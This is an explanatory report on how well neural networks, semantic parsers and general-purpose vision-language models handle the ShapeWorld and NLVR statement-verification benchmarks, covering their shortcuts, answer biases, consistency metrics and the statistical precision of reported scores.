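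Even the word "bottom" can be misinterpreted in scatter images. AllenNLP, a software library for language research, includes functions for NLVR that define the bottom objects in a box as those with the largest y. Because y gives the top of an object, this rule works for towers, where all the blocks are the same size, but can pick the wrong object when sizes differ. For example, a large square with its top at 70 and a height of 30 would rest on the floor of the box, at 100, while a small circle with its top at 75 and a height of 10 would end at 85. The function would choose the circle, although the square reaches lower.

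Programs can reproduce most of these human judgements. Goldman and colleagues examined 100 training sentences and estimated that their formal language could express about 95% of them. Wu and colleagues paid three programmers to translate every distinct sentence into Python, using a library of 66 functions. Each programmer saw the sentence with one image and its label. The program then had to give the right answer for all the sentence's other images, which the programmer couldn't see.

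The programmers managed this for almost every sentence, so the labels in NLVR must be fairly consistent. Their success is weaker evidence that the programs capture exactly what the writers meant. Most sentences come with only four images, so random guessing would get all four right one time in 16. A program with the wrong threshold for "touching" will still pass if none of the images has a gap near that threshold.

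## How well did systems built for NLVR do, and did they understand the sentences?

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers trained systems specifically for NLVR. Some used the pixels of each image, while others used a structured list of its objects and so didn't have to recognise any shapes. No published system trained for NLVR seems to have scored above 70% on the public test set using pixels, although people score about 95%. The best system that used the object lists reached 89%. It translated each sentence into a small program, which researchers could inspect to see whether a correct answer came from a correct interpretation.

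### The first systems

Suhr and colleagues tested several systems when they released the corpus. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, in percent, next to the majority baseline.

| System | Input | Training data | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | none | 56.37 | 56.16 |
| Plain image-and-text network | pixels | 58.85 | 58.01 |
| Neural module network | pixels | 98.37 | 66.12 |
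| Feature-based classifier | object list | 99.99 | 67.68 |

The plain network summarised the image and the sentence separately, then combined the two summaries. It learned very little, even about its training data. A neural module network follows the structure of the sentence to assemble a network from small modules that each handle one step, such as finding the blue objects. It was the best 2017 system that worked from pixels, but most of what it learned from the training sentences didn't carry over to new ones. On the development sentences that Suhr and colleagues analysed by hand, it was right about 64% of the time when the sentence contained an exact number and 51% when it contained a negation.

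The feature-based classifier took simple facts from the object list, such as that an object touches a wall, and paired each one with every sequence of up to six words in the sentence. Other features recorded whether a count in the scene, such as the number of black triangles, matched a number in the sentence. The classifier learned how strongly each feature indicated "true" or "false". Many six-word sequences must occur in only one training sentence, so the classifier could use them to memorise that sentence's answers. This probably explains the 32-point gap between its training and test scores.

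When Suhr and colleagues removed the count features, the classifier's accuracy on the development data fell from 68.04% to 57.7%. Always answering "true" would have scored 55.31%, so the counts accounted for about 10 of the classifier's 13 points above that baseline. They concluded that counting is an important part of the task.

Ordinary code counted the objects for the classifier, so the result doesn't show that the classifier could count. A sentence can also be false even when its number matches. If a scene has exactly two blue circles, the number in "There are exactly two blue circles not touching the edge" matches even if one of them touches the edge. The most useful counts were probably those of smaller groups, such as the objects in one box, since the shuffled images have the same overall totals.

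### Later systems that saw pixels

Tan and Bansal (2018), in *Object Ordering with Bidirectional Matchings for Visual Reasoning*, raised the best pixel-based score to 69.7% on the public test set and 66.1% on the unreleased one. Their network compares the words with the contents of each box, so its representation of the words depends on the contents and vice versa. A simpler version that summarised the words and the box separately scored only 58.7%. Networks trained on ShapeWorld had also benefited from combining the sentence with the image early.

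Tan and Bansal's network gives each of the three boxes a score and keeps only the highest. This works for the many sentences that begin "There is a box with", which are true if any one box fits. But the highest score is the same whether one box fits or two, and Tan and Bansal found that their system failed on sentences about several boxes. They kept the method because no alternative they tried did better on the development data.

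They also trained a version that read the object lists. It scored 72.3%, only 2.6 points higher than the score from pixels. Adding a component that learned the best order in which to read the objects raised this to 73.9%. Poor vision therefore wasn't the main problem for this design, which still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong when given the exact properties of every object.

The highest published score from pixels appears to be 69.9%, reported by Yao, Xu and colleagues (2018) in *Cascaded Mutual Modulation for Visual Reasoning*. Their network, CMM, extends FiLM, which uses the sentence to rescale the image's feature maps. CMM does this in three steps, and the new maps from each step determine which words are weighted most heavily in the next. FiLM scored 61.3% in the same study.

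CMM's lead over Tan and Bansal's network is too small to mean much. The difference is about 12 of the 5,934 test examples, and a single sentence usually appears in 24. Yao and colleagues also shrank each image to 56 by 14 pixels, which made each block in a tower less than three pixels high. At that size, CMM can't have reliably distinguished shapes that touch from shapes that nearly touch. It still matched the best system, so neither score can have depended much on such details.

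Designs that had almost solved CLEVR often did badly on NLVR. The table combines CLEVR scores that Yao and colleagues collected with NLVR scores from their own work and from a later comparison by Suhr and colleagues. N2NMN is a newer neural module network that learns how to assemble its modules.

| Design | CLEVR (%) | NLVR, public test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.9 | 57.6 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 61.3 and 62.2 (two studies) |
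| N2NMN | 83.7 | 69.1 |
| CMM | 98.6 | 69.9 |

N2NMN had the lowest score on CLEVR but came within a point of the best score on NLVR. One likely reason for the low NLVR scores is the small amount of training data. CLEVR has 700,000 training questions written from templates, while NLVR has 3,163 training sentences in people's own words. FiLM reached 95.5% on the NLVR training data but only 60.1% on the development data, so it had mostly memorised the training examples. MAC, by contrast, reached only 64.2% even on the training data.

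### Consistency

Accuracy gives a system credit for each image separately, even if it misunderstands the sentence. Goldman and colleagues therefore also reported consistency, the share of sentences that a system judges correctly for every image. If a system is right with probability p on each image, and its answers are independent, it gets all four images of a sentence right with probability p⁴. For p = 0.66, this gives

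0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.19,

or a consistency of 19%.

Another system could reach 66% accuracy by understanding 32% of the sentences perfectly and guessing on the rest, since 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. It would guess all four answers correctly for one in 16 of the remaining sentences, so its consistency would be 0.32 + 0.68/16, or about 36%. The two systems have the same accuracy, but the second has almost twice the consistency because its correct answers are concentrated on the sentences it understands.

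Two systems that took pixels as input had nearly the same accuracy on the unreleased test set but different consistency. N2NMN had an accuracy of 66.0% and a consistency of 17.7%, while Tan and Bansal's network had 66.1% and 28.9%. Some of the difference in consistency may come from the order of the boxes in the images. Goldman and colleagues pointed out that a system that takes pixels as input gets 24 images per sentence instead of four, because the boxes appear in different orders. Tan and Bansal's network ignores this order when it combines the boxes, so it has only four different cases to get right. N2NMN might change its answer when the boxes move, which would give it more chances to fail.

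### Programs and true-or-false feedback

The most accurate systems on NLVR were semantic parsers, which translate a sentence into a program that runs on the object list and returns "true" or "false". A parser can learn from sentences paired with correct programs, but only people who know the programming language can write those programs. NLVR provides only the true-or-false labels. The parser therefore generates many programs for each sentence, runs them, and receives a reward for those whose answer matches the label.

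This reward is unreliable because there are only two possible answers. Dasigi, Gardner and colleagues write in *Iterative Search for Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2019) that half of all valid programs return the right answer, whatever the programs mean. In an example from Lee, Kim and Jung's *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023), the sentence is "There is a blue square" and the image contains both a blue square and a black circle. A program that checks for a black circle returns "true" and earns the reward. Researchers call such programs "spurious".

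Goldman and colleagues dealt with this by rewarding a program only if it was right for all four images of a sentence. The invented images below show how this works for the sentence "There is a box with 3 items of all 3 different colors." As in the NLVR writing task, C contains the same objects as A, and D contains the same objects as B.

| Image | First box | Second box | Third box | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
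| A | black circle, blue triangle, yellow square | yellow circle, yellow square | black triangle | true |
| B | blue square | black square, yellow circle, blue circle | yellow triangle, yellow triangle | true |
| C | black circle, black triangle | yellow square, yellow square, blue triangle | yellow circle | false |
| D | blue square, blue circle, yellow circle | black square, yellow triangle | yellow triangle | false |

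Suppose the parser proposes one correct program and three wrong ones.

| What the program checks | A | B | C | D | All four right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box has three items of three colours | true | true | false | false | yes |
| The image has a blue object | true | true | true | true | no |
| A box has only a black triangle | true | false | false | false | no |
| A box has both a black and a blue object | true | true | false | false | yes |

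If image A were the only one used, all four programs would earn the reward. The check for a blue object fails on C, which has the same objects as A but a different label. The check for a lone black triangle passes on A, C and D but fails on B. The last program passes on all four images, even though it doesn't check for yellow or the number three.

Out of 10,000 programs that answer at random, about 5,000 would pass on a single image and 625 on all four, so requiring all four greatly reduces the number of spurious programs but doesn't eliminate them. When Goldman and colleagues instead rewarded programs for each image separately, their parser's accuracy on the development data fell from 85.7% to 58.2%, and its consistency from 67.4% to 11.2%.

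### Four parsers

Even with the stricter reward, a parser trained from scratch is unlikely to find correct programs. Goldman and colleagues trained one this way, and it scored 53.2% on the development data, worse than always answering "true". They solved the problem by writing programs by hand for 106 of their generalised sentence patterns, then filling in specific colours, shapes, numbers and so on to generate 6,158 sentences with known programs.

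A parser trained on the generated sentences alone scored 66.9% on the public test set. Training on the NLVR labels raised this to 81.7%. During this stage, the system also recorded which programs had earned rewards for each pattern, so it could try them on other sentences with that pattern. A second network that reranked the candidate programs brought accuracy to 84.0%.

Dasigi and colleagues gave their parser fewer than 40 rules linking words to parts of programs, such as "yellow" to the function that selects yellow objects, and wrote no programs for whole sentences by hand. During training, they penalized the parser for each part that was linked to a word in the sentence but missing from the program. This penalty would apply to the last program in the example above, which doesn't include the number three.

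Their parser also progressed from short programs to long ones. The researchers first searched all programs up to a fixed length and trained the parser on those that passed. They then used the parser to guide a search for slightly longer programs, and repeated the process. The first search found a passing program for 51% of the training sentences, including simple ones like "There is a tower with four blocks." Three rounds later, the search found one for 73%, and the parser could handle "The tower with three blocks has a yellow block over a black block." A version without the word rules or the initial set of short programs scored 56.4% on the public test set, about the same as always answering "true".

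Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, used the fact that different sentences often share a phrase. The programs for "There are two boxes with three yellow squares" and "There are three yellow squares" should represent "three yellow squares" in the same way. Spurious programs are unlikely to do so, so Gupta and colleagues added a reward for programs that represent a shared phrase consistently.

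This required them to change the programming language that Dasigi and colleagues had used. In the old language, the correct programs for "There is a tower with exactly one block" and "There is a tower with a black item on the top" started with different checks, one for a box and the other for an object. Redesigning the language increased consistency on the public test set from 61.3% to 69.6%, and the new reward added only another 1.4 points, so most of the improvement came from people choosing a better set of functions.

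Lee and colleagues took the candidate programs that had given the correct answer on all four images of a sentence and ran them on up to 80 more images from similar sentences. The correct answers for these new sentence-image pairs were unknown, so the system compared each program's answers with the majority answers and discarded programs that differed too often. The table gives the results for all four parsers, in percent.

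| Parser | Public test: accuracy | Public test: consistency | Unreleased test: accuracy | Unreleased test: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | 84.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 63.9 |
| Dasigi and colleagues | 82.4 | 61.3 | 82.9 | 64.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 86.3 | 71.0 | 89.5 | 74.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 89.4 | 74.2 | 89.4 | 76.3 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those of systems that worked from pixels. The parsers had the object lists, but so did Tan and Bansal's best network, which scored only 73.9%. The parsers also had hand-written functions for concepts such as "touching a wall" and "top", so they had to learn only which functions each sentence needed and how to combine them, not what the concepts meant.

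### Did the parsers find the right programs?

All four parsers were more consistent than their accuracy would predict. If a parser's answers were independent, 89.4% accuracy would give 64% consistency, but Lee and colleagues' parser, which had that accuracy, reached 74.2% on the public test set. If its wrong programs gave the right answer half the time by chance, it found the right program for about 72% of the sentences and was consistent on another 2% by luck. The true share of right programs may be lower, because a slightly wrong program can be consistent much more often than a random one.

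The parsers also gave many correct answers on sentences where they made mistakes. Goldman and colleagues' parser made at least one mistake on 35% of the sentences in the public test set, but only 16% of its answers were wrong. It must therefore have been right on about 54% of the images for those sentences, which is close to guessing.

Many of the parser's mistakes came from combining the parts of a sentence wrongly. Goldman and colleagues examined 50 sentences on which it had failed, and about half contained a description with several conditions or with another description inside it. In "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items", the parser ignored the yellow circle. It interpreted a sentence about a box with exactly three objects, including one circle, as a claim about exactly three circles. The sentences it got right and wrong both averaged about 11 words, so length wasn't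 the problem. The parser could sometimes handle complex structures, which also appeared in 12% of the correctly translated sentences that the researchers sampled.

Wrong programs survived in training too. Lee and colleagues took 30 training sentences and labelled by hand their candidate programs, all of which had passed the test on the sentence's own images. Their voting method discarded only 40% of the wrong programs, though nearly every program it discarded was wrong. A stricter setting discarded 82% of them but made the final parser less consistent, perhaps because it removed too many useful programs early in training.

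For one of their examples, "There are 2 black blocks", the labels did not rule out even a program that only checked whether any box contained an object. Every NLVR image satisfies that check, so all the labels for the sentence must have been "true". Programs for "exactly two" and "at least two" black blocks also passed. Lee and colleagues counted "exactly two" as the right interpretation, but their vote favoured "at least two". Goldman and colleagues had read "there are 2" as "at least two", so the same program could be right by one team's standard and wrong by the other's.

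## Which shortcuts give right answers without the reasoning?

The simplest shortcut is to give the same answer to every item. If half the statements in a test are true, this scores 50%, which is easily recognized as chance. The score on only part of a test is more misleading, because a model that always answers "false" gets every false statement right.

### Always "true" or always "false"

In their 2017 experiments, Kuhnle and Copestake measured accuracy separately on each type of item, by having ShapeWorld generate test sets of one type at a time. The table shows the results for spatial statements, in percent, for three networks:

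- The text-only network never received the image.
- The multiplying network summarised the image and the sentence separately and multiplied the two summaries.
- The co-attention network linked the image to single words, to phrases and to the whole sentence.

Specific captions describe both objects fully, as in "A red circle is to the left of a cyan semicircle." General captions use broader terms such as "a shape". The scores come from training, but the networks never saw the same item twice because the program kept generating new ones.

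| Type of item | Text only | Multiplying | Co-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 52 | 57 | 63 |
| True, specific | 85 | 45 | 83 |
| True, general | 95 | 4 | 60 |
| False, direction reversed | 11 | 98 | 36 |
| False, first object altered | 13 | 87 | 69 |
| False, second object altered | 15 | 88 | 69 |

The multiplying network answered "false" to nearly everything. It rejected 98% of the captions with a reversed direction, but it also rejected 55% of the specific true captions and 96% of the general true ones, so the 98% doesn't show that it could tell left from right. The text-only network answered "true" to nearly everything.

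Overall accuracy hides this. Let t be the share of true captions that a network calls "true", and f the share of false captions that it calls "true". If half the captions are true, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (t − f)/2.

The overall score depends only on the difference between the share of true captions a network calls "true" and the share of false captions it calls "true". The multiplying network called about 9% of false captions "true", so its overall score of 57% implies that it called about 23% of true captions "true". The text-only network called about 87% of false captions and about 91% of true captions "true". The two networks gave opposite answers to most captions, yet their overall scores were only five points apart.

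Whether a network favours "true" or "false" seems fairly arbitrary. On statements about quantity, the text-only network mostly answered "false", getting 23% of true captions right and 94% of false ones. Kuhnle and Copestake took such constant answers as a sign that a network had failed to learn the task.

### Checking only that the objects are there

The co-attention network had the best overall score, and its errors followed a different pattern. It accepted 64% of the captions with a reversed direction, about the same share as for the general true captions, but only 31% of the captions with an altered object. It evidently used the picture, but mostly to check whether the right objects were in it.

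Suppose a model given the caption "A red circle is to the left of a cyan semicircle" only checks whether the picture contains a red circle and a cyan semicircle, and answers "true" if it finds both. It gets every true caption right but every caption with a reversed direction wrong, because both objects are still in the picture. If the program has altered an object, for example by changing "red circle" to "green circle", the model is right unless the picture also contains a green circle.

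The table shows its score on an invented but plausible test in which half the captions are false, a third of the false ones have a reversed direction, and an altered object is absent from the picture 90% of the time.

| Type of item | Share of the test | Model's accuracy | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1/2 | 100% | 50 |
| False, direction reversed | 1/6 | 0% | 0 |
| False, object altered | 1/3 | 90% | 30 |
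| All items | 1 | | 80 |

The model scores 80% without comparing any positions. More generally, if r is the share of false captions with a reversed direction and q is the chance that an altered object is absent, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (1 − r)q/2.

With q at 90%, this gives a score of 95% if the program never reverses the direction and 50% if it always does. The same model's score can therefore differ by 45 points depending on how the experimenter makes false captions.

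FiLM scored 77% on explicit spatial statements in 2019, which is lower than the shortcut's score in this example. Kuhnle found that every design in that experiment scored 7 to 11 points higher on true captions than on false ones. The shortcut would produce a gap in the same direction, but a much larger one if a model relied on it alone.

The shortcut works even better in scenes with only two objects, because an altered object is almost never there by chance. With the same mix of captions, it would score about 83%, close to the 81% to 85% that FiLM and two older designs reached on such scenes in 2018. The match could be a coincidence, since the actual mix may have been different, and those networks had probably also memorised combinations of colour and shape. Measuring accuracy on the reversed captions alone would have shown whether the networks compared positions.

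### Checking for any gray circle

Superlatives have a similar shortcut. To judge "The leftmost circle is gray", a model can check whether any circle is gray. This gives the wrong answer only when the picture has a gray circle but the leftmost circle is another color.

Suppose the picture has two circles, and the program makes false statements by giving the leftmost one a wrong colour at random. With seven equally common colours, the other circle will have the named colour one time in seven. The model then gets 6/7 of the false statements right and scores

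1/2 + (1/2 × 6/7) ≈ 93%.

With three circles, the score is 87%, because either of the other two circles might be gray. If the program instead makes a third of the false statements by swapping "leftmost" and "rightmost", the score with two circles drops to 79%, because the pictures for those statements always contain a gray circle.

The shortcut could therefore explain all of the 85% that the MC design scored on superlatives in 2019, but not quite all of the 97% that FiLM and RelNet scored.

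### Cues in the wording or the picture alone

A model can sometimes do well without combining the sentence and the image. Researchers check for this with single-modality baselines, which are models that receive only the text or only the image. If the test works as intended, neither should do better than a model that always gives the same answer.

Kuhnle ran both baselines on his later ShapeWorld data. The image-only network usually scored about 50% and never more than 55%. It did best on comparative statements, where it judged 50% of true captions and 65% of false ones correctly. Some arrangements of objects must therefore make a true caption less likely.

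The text-only network scored around 60% on most sets. Kuhnle traced this mainly to the held-out combinations, which could appear in training captions only if the captions were false. In one set of existence statements, 7.5% of the validation captions mentioned such a combination, and the network got all of them right. A model that rejects these captions and answers "true" to everything else will score 50 + 7.5 = 57.5% without seeing a picture.

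The 2017 data had another cue. On existence statements about scenes with several objects, the text-only network scored 62% in training and 67% on the test. It was right on 100% of one type of false caption, which the program made using colours and shapes that did occur in the picture. These captions have to name both a colour and a shape, because naming only one would make them true. For a picture of a blue circle and a red pentagon, "There is a blue shape" is true, but "There is a blue pentagon" is false. A network could learn from the wording alone that captions naming both are more likely to be false. The network got only about half of the true captions right, which fits this explanation.

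Suhr and colleagues ran the same checks on NLVR. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs for the two networks.

| Baseline | Training | Development | Public test | Unreleased test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 56.37 | 55.31 | 56.16 | 55.43 |
| Text only | 58.36 | 56.61 | 57.18 | 56.21 |
| Image only | 56.79 | 55.35 | 56.05 | 55.33 |

The text-only network gained one or two points over the majority baseline, and the image-only network gained almost nothing. The way Suhr and colleagues collected the sentences nearly guarantees the text-only result. Each sentence was meant to fit two of its four images, so a model given only the sentence should be right half the time. A later check changed 8.2% of the labels, and each change can add at most one right answer. Even a model that had memorised the more common answer for every sentence could therefore reach only about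 58%, which is what the text-only network scored on its training data.

These results rule out strong cues in the sentence or the image alone, but not crude ways of combining the two. Neither check would detect the object-presence shortcut, because it needs the sentence to specify an object, such as a red circle, and the image to check whether that object is present. Given both, it scored 80% in the example above.

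NLVR's reshuffled images partly protect against that shortcut, because no check of the whole image's contents works on them. But a crude check within each box can still give the right answer, as it did for some of the semantic parsers' wrong programs.

### Size and height as signs of depth

Current models can use shortcuts learned in earlier training. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested models on drawings of two overlapping shapes and asked about their depth order, much as ShapeWorld does with "in front of" and "behind". In one set, the shape in front was always drawn larger. In a second set, Zhang balanced the drawings so that neither size nor height in the picture predicted the answer, and a model had to see which shape covered part of the other. The table shows results, in percent, for four open models answering directly.

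| Model | Accuracy, front shape larger | Accuracy, balanced | Lower shape judged closer, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84 | 52 | 96 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91 | 64 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82 | 79 | 62 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 92 | 88 | 57 |

InternVL3-8B looked as good as Molmo-7B-D on the first set, but it was 24 points worse on the balanced set, where it usually treated the lower shape as the closer one. That guess is sensible for a photograph of things standing on the ground, where nearer things tend to appear lower, but it has no basis in a drawing of flat shapes.

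The strongest models don't seem to depend on such guesses. Five of the six closed frontier models that Zhang tested scored 100% on another set of overlapping shapes, where the front shape was never the larger one.

### Do current models still favour one answer?

Some models favor answering "yes", and this bias can be extreme in older models. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. One of its tests was Winoground, which pairs photographs with captions that contain the same words in a different order. Half the right answers are "yes", but the model answered "yes" 95% of the time. It was right on 53% of the items, and right on both items of a pair only 7% of the time.

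A model that ignores its input and answers "yes" with probability y gets both items of a pair right with probability y(1 − y). This is 25% if it answers "yes" half the time, but only about 5% if it answers "yes" 95% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 was therefore barely better than a model that ignores its input and nearly always gives the same answer.

Chan and colleagues reduced the model's bias toward "yes" by shifting some of its attention from the fixed opening of the prompt to the image and the question. On Winoground, the share of "yes" answers fell to 75%, and accuracy on pairs rose to 19.5%. Much of that gain may have come from guessing more evenly, since random guessing with 75% "yes" answers would get about 19% of pairs right. But accuracy on single items also rose, from 53% to 58%, which more even guessing can't explain.

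Newer models usually have a weaker bias. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models on 895 yes-or-no questions about spatial relations in photographs. The correct answer was "yes" for 63% of them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | All items | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81 | 80 | 83 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81 | 87 | 71 |
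| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 88 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 80 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79 | 81 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on similar questions | 85 | 93 | 72 |

GLM-4.1-9B and InternVL3.5-4B have the same overall accuracy, but only InternVL3.5-4B has a large gap in accuracy between "yes" and "no" items. Sousa and colleagues interpret such gaps as a tendency to agree with whatever the question describes. Harder "no" items, or less reliable labels on them, could contribute to the gap but can't fully explain it, because GLM-4.1-9B did slightly better on "no" items than on "yes" items.

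The extra training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy by six points but made it worse on items where the correct answer was "no". "Yes" was the more common answer in both the training data and the test, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger tendency to answer "yes". If the correct answer had been "no" for half the test items, the gain would have been about four points.

Balanced answers don't guarantee sound reasoning either. Sousa and colleagues had another model compare each written explanation with a list of the objects and relations in the photograph. It rated the explanation as poorly grounded for 45% of GLM-4.1-9B's right answers and 25% of GPT-5.4's. These ratings are rough, since they agreed only moderately with people's ratings. People agreed no better with one another, though.

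Models sometimes lean towards "no" instead. The same LLaVA-1.5 model answered "yes" only 42% of the time on MME, a more general test where half the answers should be "yes". *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on paired questions about photographs, but leaned towards "no" after training on preferred and rejected answers. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" on yes-or-no questions among text-only language models.

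A one-sided result can also have several causes. A model may tend to agree with claims, favour the word "yes", or favour whichever option the prompt lists first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated these causes in ten frontier models by varying how it asked text-only moral questions, and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer. The same method would work for verifying statements about coloured shapes. An experimenter could ask for "true" or "false" in both orders, then replace the words with letters.

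### Controls that expose a shortcut

Separate accuracy rates for true and false items expose a model that always gives the same answer. They are less useful for detecting the object-presence shortcut, which gets 100% of true captions and 60% of false ones right in the example above. A model with some spatial ability and a bias towards answering "true" could produce the same rates. Accuracy by item type distinguishes the two, because the shortcut gets 90% of the altered captions right and none of the reversed ones.

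A minimal pair is two items that differ in one detail and have opposite answers. For example, the statement can stay the same while the circle and the semicircle change places in the picture. A model that always gives the same answer, relies only on the wording or checks only whether the objects are present will answer both items the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. Minimal pairs therefore expose a shortcut even if the experimenter doesn't know which one to look for. NLVR's consistency score works on the same principle.

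But a pair can fail to reveal a shortcut if the misleading cue changes along with the answer. Suppose the shape in front is also the lower one, and the experimenter creates a second drawing by swapping the two shapes' identities. A model that always picks the lower shape will be right both times. Zhang avoided this by placing the front shape lower in only half of the balanced drawings.

Testing a model without the images shows how much of its score depends on them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports this test on three open models. On a task with mixtures of shapes, Qwen3.5-27B scored 36% with the images and 38% without them, Gemma4-31B scored 42% and 41%, and GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 37% both times. Many of the scores in this study that did not fall without the images came from models repeating one answer that matched the most common label.

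Results from a blank picture are harder to interpret in statement verification, because "There is a red circle" is false of a blank picture and a model that switches to "false" may be judging it correctly. Swapping in a different picture avoids this problem. Zhang tested questions about left and right on 151 photographs and their mirror images, which reverse the correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on 91% of the original photographs and 95% of the mirrored ones, so its answers depended on the picture rather than on a preference for "left" or "right".

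## How do general-purpose vision-language models score, and how exact are those scores?

The main scores for general-purpose models on ShapeWorld and NLVR date from 2024, when Wang and colleagues tested five models on both without training them for either. The best model, GPT-4o, scored between 81% and 97%. Each score comes from only 100 items, which is enough to show that GPT-4o was better than the other models but not much more.

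### The 2024 benchmark

Wang and colleagues put together nine tasks on simple drawings to test whether models see lengths, angles and positions precisely, as opposed to recognising familiar things. Three tasks used ShapeWorld: spatial statements about scenes with exactly two objects, spatial statements about scenes with several objects, and superlatives. A fourth used NLVR. In three others, the model had to say whether an angle was acute or obtuse, whether two lines were equally long, and whether a figure followed the same geometric rule as two examples. In the last two, it had to solve mazes, with a different maze size in each task.

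To limit the cost of running commercial models, they picked 100 items at random for each task.

The ShapeWorld prompt lists the seven possible colours and eight possible shapes, includes the instruction "think step by step", and specifies a fixed format for the final "yes" or "no". The list helps because a model that would otherwise label a shape "pink" can match it to the listed colour "magenta".

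The NLVR prompt explains the three boxes, the walls between them, and the difference between tower and scatter images. It also adds a rule, not found in the corpus, that an object very close to an edge or wall, "e.g., within 10 pixels", counts as touching it. In NLVR's coordinates a box is 100 pixels high and a tower block is 20, so the rule allows a gap of half a block. The people who labelled NLVR judged by eye, and many would probably have said that an object that far from the wall wasn't touching it. The rule also doesn't cover when two objects touch each other.

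Wang and colleagues don't report their ShapeWorld settings in the paper or in the instructions published with their code. They don't say how many objects count as "multiple", how the program made its false statements, or what share of the correct answers were "yes". If a model only checks whether the objects are present, such choices can change its score by as much as 45 points.

### What the models of 2024 scored

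The table shows accuracy in percent for the models that received only the image and the prompt. LLaVA-1.5, the open model from 2023 that tended to answer "yes" to everything, appears in a smaller and a larger size. G-LLaVA is a related model trained on geometry problems.

| Model (tested in 2024) | Spatial, two objects | Spatial, several objects | Superlative | NLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 48 | 55 | 35 | 53 |
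| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 51 | 47 | 61 | 48 |
| G-LLaVA-7b | 43 | 54 | 43 | 49 |
| GPT-4V | 77 | 60 | 61 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 82 | 92 | 81 |

The eight scores for the two LLaVA-1.5 models average 50%, so there is no sign that these models could do any of the four tasks.

GPT-4o scored 81% on NLVR, which is below human accuracy but well above 70%, a score that no system trained on the corpus seems to have exceeded when working from the raw images. On superlatives it scored 92%, close to the 97% that FiLM reached after training on 500,000 ShapeWorld items, although the two sets of items may have differed in difficulty.

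Both GPT models did worse when the scene had more than two objects, as one would expect from distractors. GPT-4V dropped by 17 points and GPT-4o by 15. The object-presence shortcut scored about 83% on two-object scenes in the earlier example, so it could reach GPT-4V's 77% on those scenes but not GPT-4o's 97%.

These were also among GPT-4o's best tasks. In the same benchmark, it scored 63% on telling acute angles from obtuse ones and 57% on judging whether two lines were the same length, where guessing gives 50%.

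### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published scores for newer general-purpose models on ShapeWorld statements, NLVR or this set of tasks. Wang and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2025, but their abstract still uses GPT-4o as the example of a state-of-the-art model. The latest available scores are therefore from 2024 and are a poor guide to what models can do now.

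Other tests on drawn shapes give some idea of the change. The closest is BlindTest. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, 2024) used it to test four leading models on seven tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap. The models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. People should score 100%. Alibaba's Qwen group later published scores for newer models on a test it lists as "VlmsAreBlind", after the paper's title.

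| Model | Year | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 96.9 |

The first score comes from the original study and the rest from Qwen, which may have used different prompts or averaged the tasks differently, so a two-point gap between rows means little. The rise to 97% is too large for those differences to explain, and it came from a fairly small open model. SemiAnalysis dates the first Qwen3.5 release to February 2026, so even this result is most of a year old.

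By 2025, vision-language models could reliably name simple shapes. *CIVET* (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on single drawn objects. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrongly named cases, were between 96 and 100 for squares, circles, triangles and stars. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) reports perfect scores for several models on easy synthetic images where colour was the feature to notice, but lower scores as the images got harder.

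Much stronger models tested in 2026 still failed on some drawings. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested whether models from three families could copy out grids of filled and empty cells. The models did far better when text characters marked the cells than when the cells were plain black and white squares. *JigShape* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other models on jigsaw puzzles. On puzzles with 12 rows and 12 columns, each model placed fewer than 1% of the pieces correctly. Random placement would get 1 in 144, or 0.7%.

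But ShapeWorld's statements don't require a model to copy 225 cells or place 144 pieces. In Zhang's experiments, five closed models could tell every time which of two overlapping shapes was in front, and Gemini 3.7 Flash could usually count 150 dots. Models that can do either would probably score close to 100% on the spatial and superlative sets. NLVR scores are harder to predict because some of the labels are debatable. This is only a forecast because nobody has run the test yet, though it would cost little.

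### How much 100 items can show

A model's score on 100 items is an estimate of its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items. If the model's accuracy on the sample is a, and the n items are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

A score of 60% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy in roughly 95% of samples.

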